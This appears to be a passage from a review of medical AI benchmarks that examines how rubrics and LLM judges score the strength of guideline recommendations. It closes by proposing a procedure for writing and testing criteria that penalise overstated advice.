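Existing benchmarks mostly use graded scales for qualities other than the strength of a recommendation. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) tested 22 models on 47 questions about women's health, using the same 23 criteria for every answer. Four criteria have three levels: alignment with guidelines, clinical considerations, differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) and follow-up. The two criteria closest to the firmness of advice, "certainty calibration" and "appropriate uncertainty", are yes-or-no. The paper doesn't define the three levels of guideline alignment, so an answer that chose the right drug but recommended it too strongly could plausibly get either the top level or the middle one.

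Overstatement could still lower a model's score considerably on this benchmark, because failing a criterion subtracts points as well as earning none. Raw scores run from −58 to 92, a range of 150 points. Failing certainty calibration makes a difference of 5 raw points, and failing appropriate uncertainty makes a difference of 7. Failing both lowers the final score by 8 percentage points, which is more than the 5 points that separated the best two models.

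But the judges often disagreed about these qualities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of only 0.190 on the uncertainty category and 0.285 on communication, which includes certainty calibration. They agreed more on completeness, at 0.501, although three of its four criteria use graded scales. Each category mixes several criteria, so these figures don't measure agreement on firmness alone, but they suggest that uncertainty itself is hard to judge, whatever the number of grades. Maurya and colleagues also instructed every model to state its level of certainty, so the scores may be too high for models that wouldn't do so unprompted.

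### Google's scale for the severity of errors

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes a much larger benchmark with a four-point scale. It is based on 436 articles in BMJ Best Practice, an online reference for doctors. Gemini 3 Flash converted each article into structured records, including decision trees that show how treatment depends on the patient's condition and earlier treatment, and then wrote patient cases from the branches. The core benchmark has 3,200 cases, divided equally between differential diagnosis, investigations, treatment and complications. Gemini 3.8 Flash compares each management plan with the reference and gives it one of the four grades.

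| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4, adherent | Matches the recommendation or is an equally appropriate alternative |
| 3, minor deviation | Suboptimal but safe, such as leaving out routine monitoring |
| 2, moderate deviation | A clinically significant omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm |
| 1, major deviation | A contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed life-threatening sign |

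These grades measure how much harm an error could do. If D is the first-line treatment, answers A and B both have the right drug and would probably get a 4, while C would probably get a 2. The judge's instructions also include "disregard stylistic wording", which is sensible in general, but a judge could easily treat the difference between "start" and "consider" as style.

The strength of the recommendation may not reach the judge. The structured records label each treatment as first-line, second-line or adjunct (an addition to the main treatment), but they have no field for strength. A first-line drug can still be a conditional recommendation if it is the best available treatment but many patients would reasonably refuse it. A word such as "consider" would appear in the record only if the model copied it into the notes.

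The firmness of a recommendation affects the grade when it leads to a different action. The instructions class invasive surgery before trying simpler treatment as a moderate deviation, and lifelong hormone treatment before the confirmatory tests are back as a minor one. They also distinguish useful hedges from evasive ones. A plan can postpone a non-urgent test without losing marks if it gives clear triggers for ordering the test later.

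The benchmark also provides evidence that models understate firm advice. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had the relevant extract from the reference in its prompt, 3.8% of its plans still fell short of the top grade. In about a quarter of these, it hedged or postponed something the reference recommended doing immediately, or treated an urgent case as routine. That proportion is rough because Gemini classified the errors and no clinician checked them. When the prompt contained the full article instead, Gemini usually postponed or declined an immediate spinal scan for a patient with back pain and measurable weakness in one foot, because it applied a rule for uncomplicated back pain.

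Bergamaschi and colleagues' headline figure, "guideline adherence", is the share of plans with the top grade, so a plan that misses a monitoring test counts the same as one that includes a dangerous drug. With web search, Gemini 3.6 Flash's adherence rose from 79.3% to 80.0% and its minor deviations fell from 9.0% to 7.8%, but its moderate deviations rose from 11.0% to 11.4%. Both rises are small enough to be chance, but a reader who saw only the adherence figure would see a simple improvement. The full grade distributions are available for the core benchmark.

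On 200 AI-written plans, the judge gave the same grade as the physician 89% of the time and came within one grade 96% of the time. These figures make the judge look better than it is, because physicians gave 158 of the plans the top grade, and a judge that gave every plan the top grade would have matched them 79% of the time. The kappa works out to about 0.67. The judge gave the top grade to 13 of the 42 plans that physicians marked down.

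The physicians also saw an earlier version's rating before confirming or correcting it, which may have biased them towards it. The researchers then tuned the judge on the same 200 cases they used to measure agreement, so it will probably do worse on new cases. Only one of the plans contained a major deviation. Bergamaschi and colleagues call for independent, blinded validation with more severe errors.

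The paper tested whether presentation affects the grade by rewriting the plans to more than twice their length without changing the clinical actions, and 96% of grades stayed the same. It didn't test making the advice firmer or softer, which would have needed only one more set of rewrites.

Their other limitations also affect conditional advice. They acknowledge that good care often departs from a reference to respect a patient's preferences, but the cases are fixed texts, so a model can't ask what the patient wants. They also note that detailed criteria may reward exhaustive answers. Nine primary care physicians working without AI reached only 50.5% adherence, partly because they wrote concisely and left things out. A severity scale can therefore still favour answers that include more.

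### Weights tied to the evidence

In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) propose weighting a criterion's points by the research behind it. They object that HealthBench relies on physicians' opinions, which can build in regional biases and personal habits. They are especially concerned about African health systems, where resources and diseases can differ from what guidelines written elsewhere assume. They also propose linking rubrics to specific versions of guidelines and allowing the context to override the usual rule.

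A lower weight makes an optional treatment less important to the score, but like any change in points, it doesn't test how an answer words the advice. If a rubric halved the points for "names drug D" because the evidence was weak, answer C would lose fewer points for leaving the drug out, but answers A and B would still tie.

Weighting by evidence can also misjudge a criterion's importance. In the earlier lung cancer example, a criterion about chemotherapy would keep its full weight even though the recommendation is conditional. A criterion about treating a brain bleed in a patient on warfarin would lose weight, although the bleed is life-threatening. The contextual overrides that Mutisya and colleagues propose might correct the weight in the brain bleed case. For conditional advice, the most useful part of their proposal is the link to the guideline, which would let a physician look up the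 strength of the recommendation and write a criterion about it. Zhao and colleagues have shown that such links are practical on a benchmark of 1,536 items.

*GAPS* automates more of this work. Its published sample has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria on a common type of lung cancer. An AI agent that imitates a GRADE review searches a fixed collection of sources, starting with guidelines, and notes the certainty of the evidence. It then writes the criteria and sorts the positive ones into "must-have", "should-have" and "nice-to-have".

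These labels describe how central a point is to the answer, not how strongly it is recommended. If a question asks what to do next and the guideline answers "consider drug D", D could be a must-have. The should-have tier is meant for qualifiers and conditions, so "the choice depends on the side effects" could become a separate criterion there. In effect, the agent would have split the criterion as described above. Models met fewer should-have criteria than must-have ones, which fits the idea that they often give the main advice without its conditions.

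It isn't clear how reliably *GAPS* would catch overstatement, though. The judges credit a positive criterion only if the answer has the correct qualifiers, but the examples are cancer stage, biomarkers and numerical thresholds, not whether a recommendation is optional. Penalties rise with the potential harm, and any error in the most severe class reduces the whole score to zero, which would be far too harsh for most overstatement. The scoring also deducts a little for text that matches none of the positive criteria, so an answer could lose points for telling the patient she may decline D if the agent hadn't written a criterion about it.

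### Minimum scores

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, use a minimum score instead of different weights. Their Chinese benchmark has 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria that count equally. An answer that meets fewer than 10 gets nothing. If it meets *s* criteria, its score out of 100 is:

$$100 \times \frac{\max(0,\ s-9)}{21}$$

Meeting 10 criteria therefore earns 4.8, meeting 20 earns 52.4 and meeting all 30 earns 100.

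No single criterion is compulsory, so an answer can leave out drug D and still pass the minimum. Leaving out D still loses points, though, because each further criterion met above the minimum adds 4.8 points, whether it concerns an optional drug or an urgent operation. The judge checks the answer's wording only if the criterion mentions it. Zheng and colleagues recognise that equal weights don't reflect the severity of errors, and leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

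The minimum also means that some individual verdicts can greatly affect the score. The researchers set it by having physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians mark the answers. These answers met 10.19 criteria on average, but the median was 9, so at least half of them would have scored zero. GPT-5.1, which marks the models' answers, is stricter than physicians. On the same answers, it marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%, so an answer that physicians would credit with 10 criteria might get only about 7 from GPT-5.1. Across 11 models, 2,608 answers met 8 or 9 criteria and scored zero. For some of these, a single verdict on whether "D is an option" counts as recommending D could have decided whether the answer scored at all.

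Accepting any one of several treatments would do more to make optional treatments optional. If a guideline says that doctors may consider any of three drugs, a criterion can give full credit for naming "at least one of the following". Dixit and Hosseini report that MentalHealthBench marks 609 of its criteria this way. Such a criterion removes the incentive to list all three drugs, but it still doesn't check how firmly the answer recommends the one it names.

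### A benchmark that records strength

Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, have already extracted much of the information needed to test firmness. Their benchmark, CPGBench, covers 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and includes the recommended action, context, strength and level of evidence for each. A language model turned each recommendation into a conversation, and the model under test continued it. A judge decided whether the reply followed the recommendation. Across eight models, adherence ranged from 21.8% to 63.2%.

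These adherence rates pool strong and weak recommendations. The main breakdowns are by region and medical specialty, and the overview of the method doesn't mention strength as part of the score. A model that turned every "consider" into "must" could still have a high adherence rate because it would be advising the right action.

Measuring calibration would take fairly little work, because the eight models already produced about 257,000 replies for the adherence test. Clinicians who checked the extracted information found nearly all of it correct. Tan and colleagues could sort the replies by the strength of the recommendation and have a judge grade a sample for calibration with a separate yes-or-no question, like the one Maida and colleagues asked. That would give a far better estimate than 15 weak recommendations can.

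### Writing and testing criteria for one recommendation

A physician can combine the useful parts of these designs without a new scoring system. For the recommendation "consider drug D", the procedure could be:

1. Copy the panel's exact words, and note the version of the guideline, the strength of the recommendation and the certainty of the evidence.
2. Check whether the conversation already settles the choice in favour of D. If it does, use "recommends drug D".
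3. Otherwise, write separate criteria for naming D, leaning towards it and explaining what the choice depends on, and add a penalty for presenting it as required.
4. Write four test answers of similar length that differ only in what they say about D, and have a clinician confirm this.
5. Work out the score that each answer should get, and adjust the points if the order is wrong.
6. Have the usual judge mark each answer several times, and rewrite any criterion that it often gets wrong.

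The firm, calibrated and silent test answers can follow A, B and C. The evasive answer says that D may suit some people and that "it depends on your individual situation". The table shows the correct verdicts on one possible set of criteria. Every answer earns the other 13 points.

| Criterion | Points | Firm | Calibrated | Evasive | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names drug D as a treatment for her condition | +2 | true | true | true | false |
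| Favours taking D over not taking it, whether firmly or conditionally | +2 | true | true | false | false |
| Says that the choice depends on how she weighs D's benefit against its side effects | +3 | false | true | false | false |
| Presents D as required or as the only reasonable choice | −1 or −5 | true | false | false | false |
| **Score with a 1-point penalty** | | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
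| **Score with a 5-point penalty** | | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

If D is mild, the smaller penalty is appropriate. The firm answer then scores higher than the evasive one, as it should, because it at least points the patient towards the treatment most people would choose. If D is toxic, the larger penalty makes the firm answer score lower than saying nothing. The calibrated answer scores highest with either penalty. The rubric would still give 0.90 to an answer that names D, explains the trade-off and then advises against the drug. A physician who thinks models are likely to do this should add a penalty for it.

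The judge's mistakes on the test answers show what to rewrite. If it often fails the calibrated answer on the second criterion, it is probably treating conditional advice as no recommendation, so the criterion could quote an acceptable sentence. If it gives the evasive answer the 3 points for explaining the choice, the criterion should state that a general reference to individual circumstances isn't enough. Fan and Yoon found that judges often credit such stock phrases, so it is worth testing the evasive answer even when the criterion looks clear. Marking four answers on four criteria ten times takes only 160 calls to the judge.

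### What this would cost

The extra criteria would add little to the size of HealthBench. If one conversation in 20 needed three more, the benchmark would gain about 750 criteria on top of its 48,000, or less than 2%. The effect on a single task's score can be larger in benchmarks with short rubrics. HealthBench Professional has 1,135 criteria for 525 tasks, or about two each, so adding three to a task would greatly change how its points are distributed.

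Clinicians' time costs more, because a clinician has to look up the recommendation and check the test answers. Reusable criteria could reduce the work. *Health-SCORE* condensed physicians' criteria from HealthBench's health data tasks into 29 general ones, and uses a language model to select those relevant to each conversation. A general criterion for firmness, such as "is as firm as the guideline", would be harder to use, because the judge would need the strength of the guideline's recommendation. A template such as "presents [treatment] as required" avoids this, but a physician still has to decide where it applies. *Health-SCORE* also gives every criterion the same weight, so it couldn't penalize more harmful errors more heavily.

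Many recommendations have no usable grade, because some guidelines don't grade their advice and others use grades that are hard to convert to another scale. Tayebi Arasteh had to put grades from several sources on one scale of evidence. Grades D and I from the US Preventive Services Task Force both ended up in the lowest category, although the Task Force uses D to advise against a service and I when the evidence is insufficient. When a recommendation has no grade, the safest course is to write a criterion for the content and leave out the penalty for firmness, unless several physicians agree on how strong the advice should be.

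Guidelines can also disagree about how strongly to recommend a treatment. The American guideline recommended SGLT2 inhibitors for heart failure with preserved ejection fraction less strongly than the European one did, so an answer firm enough for a European patient could be too firm for an American. If the conversation shows where the patient lives, the physician can use the local guideline. Bergamaschi and colleagues do this for 731 pairs of cases, each with separate American and international reference answers. If the location is unknown, the rubric should accept either strength.

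Strong recommendations based on weak evidence are the hardest to score, because the panel and the research point towards different levels of firmness. The findings of *Flying blind?* on NICE's monitoring advice suggest that such recommendations aren't always rare. A physician can score the advice and the evidence with separate criteria. The first follows the panel and requires firm advice, unless the physician has good reason to think the panel went too far. The second can reward an answer for saying that the evidence is limited, if the patient would benefit from knowing. A patient having routine monitoring may well want to know, but if a patient on warfarin has a brain bleed, the rubric should put treatment first and not penalise an answer for leaving the quality of the trials until later.
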